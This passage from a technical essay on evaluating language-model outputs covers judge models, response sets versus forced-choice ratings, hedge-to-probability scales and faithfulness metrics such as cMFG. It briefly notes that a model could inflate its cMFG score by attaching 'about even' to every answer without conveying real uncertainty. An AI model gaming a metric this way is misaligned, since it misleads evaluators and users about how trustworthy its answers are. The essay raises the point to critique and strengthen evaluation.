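Suppose judge A marks both readings but picks "at least one" when it can give only one answer, while judge B marks and picks only "exactly one". B scores higher on the usual comparison because it matches the most common pick and A doesn't. But A's marks, 1 and 1, have a mean squared error of 0.04 against the readers' marks, compared with 0.34 for B's marks, 1 and 0. Splitting A's marks evenly would also give weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which are closer to the readers' average probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 than B's 1 and 0 are. B would still be better at predicting which reading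 most people pick.

Collecting more picks wouldn't reveal the problem. With two readings and no mistakes by raters, the share of people who pick a reading is

share picking it = share accepting only it + share accepting both × f

where f is how often people who accept both readings pick this one. In Peter's case, 0.80 = 0.20 + 0.60 × 1. The same 0.80 would result if 80% of readers accepted only "exactly one" and nobody accepted both. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues prove that picks reveal the response sets only if raters can choose an option for every possible set. Adding "It could mean either" to the survey about Peter would be enough.

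For the published paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an example from the project's code repository, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under forced choice. Raters in these tasks judged properties such as toxicity, factuality and relevance rather than what an answer meant, but an evaluator who asks raters what an answer means faces the same problem.

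The earlier version includes a case in which five models judged whether online comments were toxic. The human raters had picked from options that the dataset reduces to "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic or hard to say". Nobody had asked them which other options they would accept, so Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for β, the probability that someone who picked the last option would also have accepted "toxic". They scored each judge by how often its ratings led to the same decision as the human ratings to allow or suppress a comment. The cut-off for suppressing a comment was a 50% chance that a rater would accept "toxic".

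| β | Judge chosen by most common pick | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets | Best of the five judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Forced choice selects Claude Sonnet 3.5 in every row. At β = 0.3, Sonnet makes the same decision as people on 55% of comments, compared with 84% for Mistral Small, so Sonnet performs 34.5% worse. The lower rows differ so much because β changes which comments count as toxic. If everyone who picked a toxic label would accept "toxic", a comment at β = 0.3 reaches the cut-off when only 29% of raters picked a toxic label, because 0.29 + 0.3 × 0.71 = 0.50.

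The table also shows a weakness in the proposed remedy. When β is 0.2 or less, squared error on response sets selects a worse judge than forced choice does, and at β = 0 the judge it selects almost always makes the wrong decision. Guerdan and colleagues argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two judges closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. But the other three had values between 0.04 and 0.11, and a model's behaviour is weak evidence of what people would accept. This is a good reason to ask raters directly. According to an estimate in the repository, about 100 items with both picks and response sets are enough to reconstruct the rest reasonably well.

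Guerdan and colleagues also simulated raters and judges, which let them compare each survey with the correct result. With one rating per item, the decision to allow or suppress was wrong for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. One rating per item worked as well as three if the options covered every response set. Rater mistakes, even at a rate of 30%, affected the choice of judge less than forced choice did, partly because the simulated judges made no such mistakes.

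### Judge models that disagree with themselves

Judge models often give the same response different scores on repeated runs. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate the quality of responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most stable judges gave their most frequent score for a response only 70–80% of the time, and the weakest only 40–50%. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found low consistency between runs and describe the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

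Girrbach and colleagues also call the scores poorly calibrated, meaning that the scores bunch near the top of the scale. Some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to responses that the dataset marked as the worse of a pair. On a five-point scale, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as agreement raised this to 92.6%, so the two responses tied in 42.5% of pairs.

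These figures show that an evaluator shouldn't rely on a single run, but the judges were rating quality, so the figures don't show how often a judge would interpret the same response differently. Part of the variation arose because each score was chosen partly at random. Always taking the most probable score would make the result repeatable, but it would hide the difference between a judge that gives "exactly one" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99%.

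A better solution is to use the judge's probabilities directly. Girrbach and colleagues multiply each score by the probability that the judge gives it and add the results. A judge that gives a 55% probability to 7 and a 45% probability to 8 produces a score of 7.45 every time. A similar method uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked if a response is good. These two methods raised average accuracy at identifying the better of two responses by up to 5 percentage points. An evaluator could likewise use a judge's probabilities for "exactly one" and "at least one" as weights, but would still have to check those weights against human readers.

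### Scoring a text by what readers do with it

Evaluators can also learn how people understand a text by watching what they do after reading it. Newman, Cohn-Gordon and Potts (2019) proposed this in *Communication-based Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* as an alternative to counting the words and phrases that a generated text shares with human-written examples. They tested it on a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to work out which one.

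Newman and colleagues collected descriptions that fitted only the intended colour, descriptions that also fitted another colour, and descriptions that fitted only a wrong one. Three people then guessed the colour from each description, and each guess scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The scores correlated at 0.70 with these three levels of quality, compared with 0.48 for the best measure based on shared words. When two trained models replaced the human listeners, the correlation was 0.58 for the literal listener and 0.55 for the pragmatic listener.

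The general formula compares S(i), the speaker's probability for each state of the world, with L(i | r), the listener's probability after the response:

M = Σ S(i) × log [S(i) / L(i | r)]

Lower values are better, and M is 0 if the two agree exactly. In the bridge example, the model gives 1912 a probability of 70% and 1913 a probability of 30%. M is 0.15 if the listener ends up at 90% and 10%, and infinite if the listener becomes certain of 1912. A model therefore scores best by conveying its uncertainty accurately, which few of the fixed grading rules reward.

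If the speaker is certain of one state i, M becomes −log L(i | r). Newman and colleagues convert this back into L(i | r), the probability that the listener infers the speaker's intended state. To judge truthfulness, the evaluator should use the true state instead, because a successful liar also leads listeners to the intended belief. If exactly one reading is true and accuracy scores are all 0 or 1, the result equals the weighted average T(r).

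The method is limited because it counts every listener mistake against the speaker and ignores grammar and tone unless they affect the listener's choice. Newman and colleagues also wanted ambiguous descriptions to get middling scores, but a single guess can only score 0 or 1. An evaluator can get a middling score by averaging many people's guesses about the same description.

Later researchers have kept parts of this approach, though not the colour game. Evans and colleagues also judge a statement by what a listener will probably take from it, but compare this with the facts instead of the speaker's intention. Guerdan and colleagues compare judges by the decisions they lead to, as well as by how closely their ratings match people's. Watching what people do is especially useful for advice. An evaluator could show people the instruction to take a tablet "biweekly", without mentioning that the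 word has two meanings, ask them to fill a pillbox for the next two weeks, and then count the tablets they put in.

### Testing whether the weights are calibrated

Weights can come from a survey, a judge model or a theory such as RSA. Whatever their source, an evaluator can test them on new readers:

1. Collect ambiguous responses and choose one reading of each to track, such as the one that would mislead people.
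2. Record the predicted weight of that reading before seeing any readers' choices.
3. Show the responses to people from the intended audience who did not help set the weights, and record which reading they adopt.
4. Group responses with similar weights, such as those between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare the average weight in each group with the share of readers who adopted the reading.
5. Calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened.

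For one reader's choice, the Brier score is

(w(i) − y)²

where y is 1 if the reader adopted reading i and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and a prediction of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

Suppose an evaluator gives the tracked reading a weight of 0.75 in each of 100 responses and shows each response to a different reader. If the weights are right, about 75 readers should adopt that reading. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 0.043, so the count should fall between 67 and 83 in roughly 95% of such tests. The table compares three possible results.

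| Readers who adopt the tracked reading | Difference from 75, in standard errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75 of 100 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 68 of 100 | 1.6 | 0.223 |
| 62 of 100 | 3.0 | 0.253 |

A result of 68 could easily be chance, but 62 is strong evidence that the weights are too high. At 62, they would be slightly worse than giving every reading a weight of 0.5. A test of this size can't detect small errors. Reducing the margin from about 8 points to 3 would take about 800 responses.

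Showing each response to only one reader can also hide errors that cancel out, as the errors for Everest and Peter did. Suppose 95% of readers adopt the tracked reading in half of the responses and 55% do in the other half. A weight of 0.75 is then off by 0.2 for every response, but the expected Brier score is still 0.188, the same as if the weight were right for every response. Weights that matched each response would lower the score by 0.04, the square of the error, to about 0.148.

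With 20 readers per response, the evaluator would notice that the responses differ. If 0.75 were right for every response, the shares would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points. In the mixed set, the standard deviation would be about 22 points, with the shares clustered around 95% and 55%. With 100 responses, the standard error of the overall share in the mixed set would be about 2.2 points, compared with 1.0 if all 2,000 choices were independent, because the result depends on which responses the evaluator happened to collect.

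### Which disagreements belong in the target

People may disagree about a response because it is ambiguous, because someone made a mistake, or because they have different standards for accuracy. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes ambiguous tasks, which give too little information to identify one interpretation, from vague tasks, which don't make clear where to draw the line.

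Only disagreement about what the response means should affect the weights. Suppose a model says a meeting started "around 2pm" when it actually started at 2:20 in the user's city. Of 100 raters, 60 call the response accurate and 40 call it inaccurate. The evaluator then asks those 40 what they thought it claimed. Five misread it as "around 12pm", ten thought it referred to another time zone, and 25 understood it correctly but thought 20 minutes was too big a difference.

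The evaluator should remove the five mistakes, leaving 95 raters. The weights are then 85/95 = 0.89 for the local-time reading and 10/95 = 0.11 for the other time zone. The disagreement over 20 minutes belongs in the accuracy score. If the evaluator uses the raters' own standards, the local-time reading scores 60/85 = 0.71, and the target is 0.89 × 0.71 = 0.63, assuming the other reading scores 0. If any answer within half an hour is correct under the benchmark's rules, the local-time reading scores 1 and the target is 0.89. The choice of standard matters much more here than removing the mistakes, which raised the target only from 0.60 to 0.63.

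Evaluators can't usually question every rater like this, but they can estimate how often people make mistakes by including some responses with only one reasonable reading. Suppose raters choose the wrong reading of these control responses 10% of the time. With two readings and an error rate e, the share of raters who choose a reading is

observed share = w(i) × (1 − e) + (1 − w(i)) × e

A reading with a true weight of 0.90 would therefore have an observed share of 0.82, and an evaluator who ignored mistakes would think the correct weight was 8 points too high. Solving for w(i) gives (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.90. This correction assumes that mistakes are equally common for both readings and for clear and ambiguous responses. It should cover only random slips. If many ordinary readers overlook the same small "not", they form a false belief, so the evaluator should keep that reading in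 the weights.

Differences in standards are harder to settle for properties such as toxicity. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs* cites several studies in which people from different cultural or demographic backgrounds rated toxicity, hate speech and stereotyping differently. Combining their ratings into a single label can hide a minority's view. If 80% of raters find a response acceptable and 20% find it toxic, the majority label is "acceptable", even if everyone in the 20% belongs to the group that the response describes. Rewriting the response more clearly wouldn't resolve this, because both groups already understand it the same way. The evaluator should report a separate target for each group, or state whose standard the benchmark uses.

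## Turning hedges into probabilities

A response such as "probably 1912" is clear about the year but not about how sure the reader should be. To score it, a grader has to replace "probably" with a number. Surveys can show what readers understand by the word, and a judge model can estimate how confident a sentence sounds. Researchers disagree about whether the number should be compared with the model's own confidence or with the facts.

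### What people mean by "probably"

Intelligence analysts faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described his office's 1951 warning that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved this wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He proposed giving each phrase a fixed range, such as 75% "give or take about 12%" for "probable".

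Kent's ranges prescribe what writers should mean by probability words, while surveys such as Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's *Perception of Probability Words* (2023) measure what readers understand by them. AI researchers now use survey results of this kind to train and check models. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to use ranges from a 2022 review of research on probability words. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) used Fagen-Ulmschneider's results to check a judge model whose instructions include scored examples of hedged sentences.

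| Kent | Eikema and colleagues | Examples from the judge's prompt, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain", 87–99% | "Certain", 90–100% | |
| "Probable", 63–87% | "Likely", 55–70% | "Probably", 69% |
| "Chances about even", 40–60% | "Possible", 40–55% | "About even", 51% |
| "Probably not", 20–40% | "Unlikely", 20–30% | "We doubt", 22% |
| "Almost certainly not", 2–12% | "Almost impossible", 10–20% | "Little chance", 13% |

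The phrases in each row are only roughly equivalent, but the second row shows how much the score depends on the source. A grader could score "probably 1912" as 0.75 using the middle of Kent's range, 0.69 using the judge's example, or about 0.62 by treating "probably" as "likely" and using the range that Eikema and colleagues chose. Neat ranges also hide the overlap in how readers interpret these phrases. Eikema and colleagues end "likely" at 70%, exactly where "quite likely" begins, but readers don't agree on such a boundary.

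### How a judge model scores a hedge

A fixed table can't cover every way of sounding unsure, so researchers use a judge model to rate a response's decisiveness. Decisiveness is how confident the response sounds, measured as the probability a reader would give the claim based on the wording alone.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva introduced the approach in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). Their prompt gave the judge scored examples about the television series *Criminal Minds*. "I think JJ appears in Criminal Minds season 6, episode 2" scored 0.8, and an answer that placed her in "either the first or second episode" scored 0.5.

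Liu and colleagues used two prompts. The first extracts the claims from a response without their hedges, and the second rates how assertive the wording is. To test the second prompt, they added hedges from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey to 300 short answers and compared the judge's scores with the survey's average for each hedge. The correlation was 0.67, much better than the 2024 prompt's 0.21, but it still leaves more than half of the variation in the survey averages unexplained. On 800 longer texts, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings.

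Some of the prompt's examples may add to the error. One assigns 0.129 to the sentence "There's little chance that anyone other than José Maria Arguedas Altamirano" directed the film *Mata*. That score fits the phrase "little chance", but the whole sentence implies that Arguedas was almost certainly the director. If the model is 90% confident that he was, a judge that follows the example will find a gap of 0.77 between the model's words and its confidence. Scoring the sentence's implied confidence in Arguedas instead, 1 − 0.129 = 0.871, would reduce the gap to 0.03.

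The prompt also tells the judge that "likely" is more assertive than "probable". Yet in the same prompt, a sentence saying that certain losses "are likely to play key roles" in evolution scores 0.267, while "was probably born in Épinal" scores 0.689. The evolution sentence may sound cautious for other reasons, but the scores show that an assertiveness rating isn't always a probability. A grader who wants a probability should give the judge a specific claim and ask how likely a reader would think the claim is.

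Later judges agree better with people, at least on short answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Eikema and colleagues checked 100 responses and found a rank correlation of 0.92 between GPT-5's ratings and their own. They had labeled the responses using the same table as GPT-5, so their result mainly shows that GPT-5 applied the table correctly.

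### Whether an either-or answer is a hedge

Treating an either-or answer as an ordinary hedge is misleading. "I think it was the first episode" makes a specific claim with reduced confidence, whereas "It was either the first or the second" makes a broader claim that the speaker may be completely sure of.

Liu and colleagues have their judge split an answer like "the first or second episode" into two claims, one for each episode. This works well if the model gives the two episodes equal probability and rules out all others. But suppose the model, asked repeatedly, names the first episode 40% of the time, the second 20% and the third 40%. If each claim has a decisiveness of 0.5, the gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.1 and 0.3, or 0.2 on average. If the grader keeps the answer as one claim, its decisiveness is 1 and the model's confidence in it is only 0.6, so the gap is 0.4. Splitting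 the answer hides its main fault, which is that it rules out the third episode even though the model often names it.

The answer "1912, or possibly 1913" limits the date to two years and suggests that 1912 is more likely. A grader could record it as a confident claim that the date is one of those two years, with the probability split between them, such as 0.7 for 1912 and 0.3 for 1913.

The answer "Tbilisi or Atlanta" to the question about Georgia's capital may reflect uncertainty only about which Georgia is meant. If the model answers "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half, a measure based on repeated answers will give it 50% confidence in each, even if it has no uncertainty about either capital. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a single confidence score is not enough for this reason. A user needs to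 know whether the uncertainty is about the fact or the meaning of the question, because rephrasing the question can help only in the second case.

### Comparing a response's wording with the model's confidence

A model expresses its uncertainty faithfully if each claim sounds as confident as the model is. Researchers usually measure the model's intrinsic confidence by asking it the same question many times. Liu and colleagues generate 20 more responses, and a judge decides whether each is consistent with the original claim. Consistent responses count as 1, contradictory ones as 0 and unclear ones as 0.5. If 14 are consistent, 2 unclear and 4 contradictory, the intrinsic confidence is (14 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.75.

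Let D(n) be the decisiveness of claim n, C(n) the model's intrinsic confidence in it, and N the number of claims in the response r. The faithfulness score is

F(r) = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |D(n) − C(n)|

Liu and colleagues give the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961." Suppose the model is certain of the first claim and states it plainly, so the gap between its confidence and its wording is 0. It is 95% confident about the year, but "possibly" conveys only 45%, a gap of 0.5. The response scores 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. Adding another plain, certain claim, such as that Obama was president, would raise the score to 0.83, but the statement about his birth would be no more faithful.

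The sampling method also matters, because only random draws directly estimate how often the model would give the same answer again. Eikema and colleagues drew responses at random so that an answer's frequency would reflect its probability, whereas Liu and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable texts.

Measuring confidence by agreement among samples is open to question. Liu and colleagues tried alternatives, including the probability the model assigns to its text and the number it gives when asked for its confidence, but left them out of their main experiments because these measures matched decisiveness poorly. The test compares confidence with decisiveness, so choosing the confidence measure that best matches decisiveness could make models look more faithful than they are.

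### The conditional mean score

A simple average of F can be misleadingly high for a model that always sounds certain. If its confidence is 1 on 90% of questions and 0.2 on the rest, its average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, although it never expresses doubt when it should.

The conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) prevents this by weighting each level of confidence equally. Researchers sort the responses into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band and 0.95 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5.

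Eikema and colleagues interpret 0.5 as meaning that decisiveness is unrelated to confidence. This is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not for a model that always hedges. If every response has the same decisiveness d, and confidence is spread evenly across the bands, then

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

The table applies this formula to three models that use the same wording for everything and compares them with two others.

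| How the model expresses confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always sounds certain, d = 1 | 0.50 |
| Always says "likely", d = 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Always says "about even", d = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Picks a decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always matches its confidence | 1.00 |

A model could raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by adding "the odds are about even" to every answer, without helping readers judge which answers to trust. So a score between 0.5 and 0.75 doesn't by itself show that a model hedges when it is unsure. A researcher also has to check whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

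### Prompting models to hedge

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. Without any instruction about uncertainty, the models had average cMFG scores of 0.36 to 0.54, and many responses contained no hedges. When the researchers chose the best of several simple prompts for each model and dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

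Some results look unreliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini both scored 0.00 without special instructions on HaluEval, a dataset on which they had to judge whether a proposed answer contained a false claim. For a yes-or-no judgement, that would mean virtually every repeated answer contradicted the first, so a measurement fault seems more likely.

The correlations are more informative than the averages. Liu and colleagues compared each model's average decisiveness with its average confidence across datasets and prompts. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation was between −0.22 and 0.23. The models hedged more when told to, but they generally did not hedge more when they were less confident.

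Their proposed solution, MetaFaith, is a system prompt that tells the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and gives it examples of hedges with probabilities from the survey. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten versions of the prompt. The table shows the average scores on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and works.

| Model | Simple request to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
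|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone account for roughly half to three quarters of each model's improvement, so much of the benefit may come from giving the model a list of phrases and what they mean. Liu and colleagues, however, conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial.

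None of these scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model could get by expressing about 50% confidence in every answer. That doesn't mean the models did this, and human annotators preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the simple prompt 83% of the time. But Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, later measured how much a model's average confidence differs from one hedge to another. A similar prompt made these differences smaller in all four models they tested. At least some of the higher scores could therefore come from hedging more often without distinguishing better between strong and weak answers.

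### Training models to hedge

Eikema and colleagues changed the models themselves. They put thousands of PopQA questions to two versions of OLMo 2 and one of Tülu 3, and sampled ten answers to each question. For each answer, they calculated how often the other samples contradicted it, found the matching hedge in their table, and had a second model add that hedge to the answer. They then trained the original models on the rewritten answers. The process needs no answer key because it trains a model to express how consistent its answers are, not whether they are right.

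The models' cMFG scores rose from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71 for Tülu 3 and to 0.78–0.79 for the two OLMo models. Asking the original models to express uncertainty had produced only 0.55–0.59. The larger OLMo model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on questions from two other datasets. A model that repeats the same hedge on every answer can't score above 0.75, so the OLMo results are stronger evidence of a link between wording and confidence than Tülu 3's result.

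But a faithful hedge can sound strange. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley is the model's best guess, but a reader could easily take the sentence as a denial and conclude that its best guess was someone else. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but he probably isn't the director" would convey the same low probability and also explain why the answer names him. In the test on PopQA, 54% of this model's answers used even stronger wording, either "impossible" or "almost impossible".

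These denials also complicate the finding that training barely affected accuracy, which fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. That rule would count "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" as correct, even though he did direct it.

They also trained a model with a different set of phrases, in which "uncertain" means 30–40% and "reasonably possible" means 55–70%. It scored 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 for the original phrases, and they conclude that the method works with any reasonable set. However, they rewrote the judge's examples to match the new phrases. The result shows that a model can learn assigned meanings for phrases and that a judge who is given those meanings can interpret its answers. Users aren't given the meanings, so someone who takes "likely" to mean 75% will be overconfident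 in answers that the original version labels "likely", which it uses for 55–70%.

### Whether each model has its own dictionary

A model could use hedges differently from people and still use them consistently. If it always said "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a grader could learn this and convert the word to the right probability. Liu and Cohan tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

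For each model and dataset, one study averaged the model's intrinsic confidence across all sentences containing a particular hedge. This average represents what the hedge means when that model uses it. The study then used it to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. Across models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on different datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

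The error within a dataset can be small even if the hedges are uninformative. If a model's confidence is usually close to 0.8, predicting 0.8 every time will work well whatever words the model uses. The average confidence levels for different hedges were close together. The typical spread between a model's hedges ranged from 8% to 29% of its average confidence. At an average confidence of 0.8, a spread of 8% would be about 6 percentage points.

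Most models seemed to keep their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. The table shows how the average rank correlation between datasets changed when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences.

| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
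| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |

For most of these models, a grader can learn something from whether a response contains a hedge but should be cautious about treating "likely" as stronger than "possibly". A table that converts hedges to probabilities, built from a model's answers on one subject, may also be badly wrong on another, so evaluators would have to rebuild it for each use. Even an accurate table would only indicate the model's confidence and wouldn't change how users understand the word.

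### Hedges in long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, often with remarks such as "wait, maybe I should check that". Gani and colleagues measured faithfulness in these steps using seven models and five sets of difficult problems in mathematics, science, law and other subjects. They estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways: from each model's hidden states, from the probabilities it gave to possible next words, and from how often it repeated a similar step when restarted from the same point.

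They also modified the cMFG score, because confidence in long texts often stays within a narrow range and leaves many of the ten bands nearly empty. Their version covers only the range of confidence that a model uses. The table shows the average results for two models, one a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Model | Hidden states | Word probabilities | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
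| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The small model looks more faithful than QwQ-32B on the first two measures and slightly less faithful on the third. Differences in scale could explain part of the disagreement. The faithfulness formula subtracts confidence from decisiveness, which makes sense only if both are probabilities, but the measure based on word probabilities is an average of logarithms that Gani and colleagues divide by 8 and limit to between 0 and 1. A different divisor would have produced different gaps from the same text.

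These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones either. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 under the original cMFG, but it would get about 0.9 under the modified version if its confidence were spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Qwen2.5 7B, a non-reasoning model, scored 0.91 on mathematics problems by the hidden-state measure, with an average decisiveness of 0.97.

Training the same Qwen model on long reasoning examples made it much more hesitant. On graduate-level science questions, its decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its confidence by the hidden-state measure stayed above 0.9. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Gani and colleagues conclude that such training makes a model sound more cautious without making the caution faithful. The prompts that had helped ordinary models barely changed the faithfulness of reasoning models.

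The finding applies to the reasoning steps, which may follow different conventions from answers. A model may write "Maybe I should check that" to begin checking a step that is probably right, so a grader who reads the phrase as 50% confidence may be misinterpreting it. Researchers would need to score the final answers separately to find out how well reasoning models communicate uncertainty to users.

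### Confidence, correctness and what readers predict

A perfectly faithful response can still be wrong. If a model answers "1912" in all 20 samples without hedging, its faithfulness score is 1 even if the bridge opened in 1913. Faithfulness resembles honesty as Evans and colleagues define it, with agreement among samples as a proxy for belief. To measure truthfulness, an evaluator has to compare the wording with the facts.

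Suppose a model answers many questions with 70% agreement among its samples, and only half of these answers are correct. It should convey 70% confidence in each answer to be faithful, but 50% to be calibrated. Methods designed for calibration may therefore not improve faithfulness. Liu and colleagues tested three of them on four models and four datasets, and the results were more mixed than their claim that such methods harm faithfulness. The simplest method, temperature scaling, raised the cMFG score in 8 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5. The other two methods reduced it drastically, in one case from 0.57 to 0.13. But the method that produced that drop is a way of estimating confidence, so the lower score may reflect a change in the estimate rather than in how honestly the model spoke.

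Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more achievable goal, because a model may have no internal signal that reliably separates its correct answers from its mistakes. They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. If it hedged instead, users would still get those answers. To hedge faithfully, a model only has to report how consistent its answers are, not whether they are correct. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors would remain, and say that developers can fix these only by giving models more knowledge.

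This is a good argument for training models to be faithful, but faithfulness can't replace accuracy in an evaluation. A user who acts on the wrong year is no better off if the model would give the same year when asked again.

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judged a text by how well it helps a reader answer related questions. The reader gives a probability for each possible answer after seeing the text, and the evaluator compares these forecasts with the facts. They first trained Llama 2 7B to include statements of confidence in its writing, then rewarded it when its texts led to better forecasts. Its texts led to better-calibrated forecasts than texts from models trained mainly to be factual, with similar accuracy. Eikema and colleagues later fine-tuned models for faithfulness instead of correctness, which avoids the need for known answers.

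We can settle the earlier example by scoring readers' forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not). If half the answers are correct and readers believe each one with 70% confidence, the average penalty is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29. If the wording leads them to 50%, the penalty is 0.25. The score also improves when a model distinguishes its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct. Telling readers "60%" every time would be calibrated, with a penalty of 0.24. If the model could identify half of its answers as 90% likely to be correct and the other half as 30% likely, the penalty would fall to 0.15.

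This method captures implied claims as well as hedges, because the reader responds to the whole text. But a knowledgeable reader may forecast well even after reading a useless answer, so evaluators should compare forecasts made before and after reading.

### When readers disagree about "likely"

All of these methods become less accurate if they reduce a hedge to a single number. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2025), Wang, Lam and colleagues instead represent each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. "Likely" might cover values from 0.5 to 0.95, with most of the weight around 0.75. They adapted the usual measures of calibration to work with these distributions, then applied the measures to language models and radiologists, whose reports often contain words like "likely" and "maybe".

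Variation in how readers interpret a phrase affects its score even if their average interpretation is exactly right. Suppose half of a response's readers take "likely" as 0.6 and half take it as 0.9, and the event happens. The Brier penalty is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for the first group and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for the second, so the mean penalty is 0.085. A grader who first averages the two readings gets 0.75, and the penalty is then only (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625.

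The difference, 0.0225, is the variance of the readings, since each lies 0.15 from the mean and 0.15² = 0.0225. This holds for any set of readings. If p(i) is the probability conveyed by reading i, p̄ is the weighted mean of these probabilities, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Σ w(i) × (p(i) − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Σ w(i) × (p(i) − p̄)²

The last term doesn't contain y, so readers' disagreement adds the same penalty whether or not the event happens. If the event in the example doesn't happen, the mean penalty is 0.585 and the penalty for the mean reading is 0.5625, so the difference is again 0.0225. For Kent's "serious possibility", with readers split evenly between 20% and 80%, disagreement would add 0.09.

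A grader should therefore score each reading of a hedge separately and average the scores. If the accuracy score is 1 minus the Brier penalty, the target for "likely" is T = 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.915. Averaging the readings first would give 0.9375, the score for a response of "75%" that everyone understood. Only the first method rewards the model for using the clearer wording. Eikema and colleagues note that people often find words more natural and numbers more precise, so a response could use both, as in "likely, about 75%".

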